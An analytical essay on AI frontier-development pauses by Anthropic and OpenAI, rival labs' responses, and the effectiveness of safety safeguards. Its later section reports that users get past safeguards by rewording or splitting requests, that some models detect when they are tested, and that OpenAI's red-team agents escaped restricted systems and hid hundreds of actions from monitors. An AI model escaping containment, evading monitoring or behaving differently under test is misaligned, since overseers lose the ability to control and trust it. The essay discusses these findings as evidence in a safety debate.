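Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day delay absurdly short. He supposes that AI might need six more generations to reach a decisive level once it can improve itself, so waiting 14 days for each would add only 84 days. Häggström's and Amodei's concerns could both be valid, since a delay can hurt a company in a close race and still be far too short to make the technology safe.

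Tech Trenches' blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the delay, because only the company knows when it had planned to begin. The post accepts that Anthropic postponed something. The prospectus for its stock market listing mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But Anthropic kept selling new products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November, so customers had little reason to switch to rivals.

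Google did not slow down, releasing three more models in its Gemini 4 series in November, according to its *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said being at the frontier was "priority zero", as Mathur (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. He attributed the faster pace to AI systems that help develop their successors, not to an opening left by competitors, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026).

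Google would probably have released these models anyway. The Information's *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model* reported that Google was already close to launching Gemini 4 in September, after falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic. ynet's *גוגל מורידה את הכפפות* reports that Alibaba and DeepSeek sped up work on their own models in China, but describes this as a response to Google's launches.

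The record up to early December 2026 shows that a leading company can hold back some training for a few weeks without an obvious commercial disaster. Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing on 19 November, and its shares rose by about 7 percent on the day Amodei announced the training delay. They might have risen anyway, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

Nobody can yet tell from these pauses how much of the work rivals took up, and whether acting alone is worthwhile depends on that. Estimating it would require knowing what Google and the Chinese companies would have done if nobody had paused. Training a model also takes months, so any response to Anthropic's November delay might not be visible until well into 2027. Holden Karnofsky's case against pausing alone concerned a halt that might last for years, and nobody has tried one.

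There is also no good evidence that one company's pause led another to pause. OpenAI stopped because of its own incidents, and Anthropic attributed its delay to its own security and alignment. OpenAI did openly copy the promise to admit evaluators, but that promise did not require it to stop anything.

Amodei still calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. Only the first reason concerns displacement, and a pause that included China would remove much of that worry. Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that bound everyone. If Amodei would refuse even that, displacement is not his decisive objection. Mowshowitz also thinks the American lead leaves more room for caution than Amodei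 believes.

### Do the safeguards work?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, finds that developers have made it harder to get dangerous help from their models. Users can still sometimes succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into harmless-looking parts. Some models can also detect when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour later. The experts recommend combining several technical safeguards, but find that there is still little evidence of how well safeguards work in practice.

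Narayanan and Kapoor think that part of this weakness is permanent. A criminal planning fraud and a salesperson could ask a model for exactly the same persuasive email. The model can't reliably tell them apart, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences elsewhere, for example in email filters. They accept that training models to refuse harmful requests deters casual misuse.

The same safeguard can stop a casual user and fail against a determined one. Suppose a filter blocks 90 percent of dangerous requests. Someone who tries once has a 10 percent chance of getting through, but someone who tries 20 times has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once. A second filter that blocks 90 percent of what passes the first would lower that 88 percent to 18 percent. This assumes that every attempt is independent and that the two filters don't share blind spots.

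In August 2026 Anthropic reported measured progress in a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that carry out alignment research. This weakens the claim that alignment research is bound to fall behind as AI improves, because more capable AI could also speed it up. But progress is easiest to measure on problems with clear scores, and researchers don't know how to score some of the most important ones, such as whether a model would behave well once it could no longer be stopped.

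OpenAI, by contrast, found that its newest model's reasoning was harder to monitor. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use people or other AI systems to check it for signs of trouble. A safeguard that works on one model may therefore work less well on the next, and developers have to keep testing it.

The September pause is some of the most direct evidence that safety work can achieve something. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and faulty settings that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The company says it repaired these faults before it resumed training, and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors noticing. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and its developers then released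 a corrected version.

Outside evaluators found other weaknesses. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that tests AI safety, found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed all the faults affecting the safeguards it was using, but they had not verified the fixes.

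These findings justify doubting that OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. They are also evidence against the belief that a pause achieves nothing, since the company used 11 days to find and repair serious faults. OpenAI could probably have run the same tests without stopping its training, but its most capable models would then have kept running in systems that its own agents could escape.
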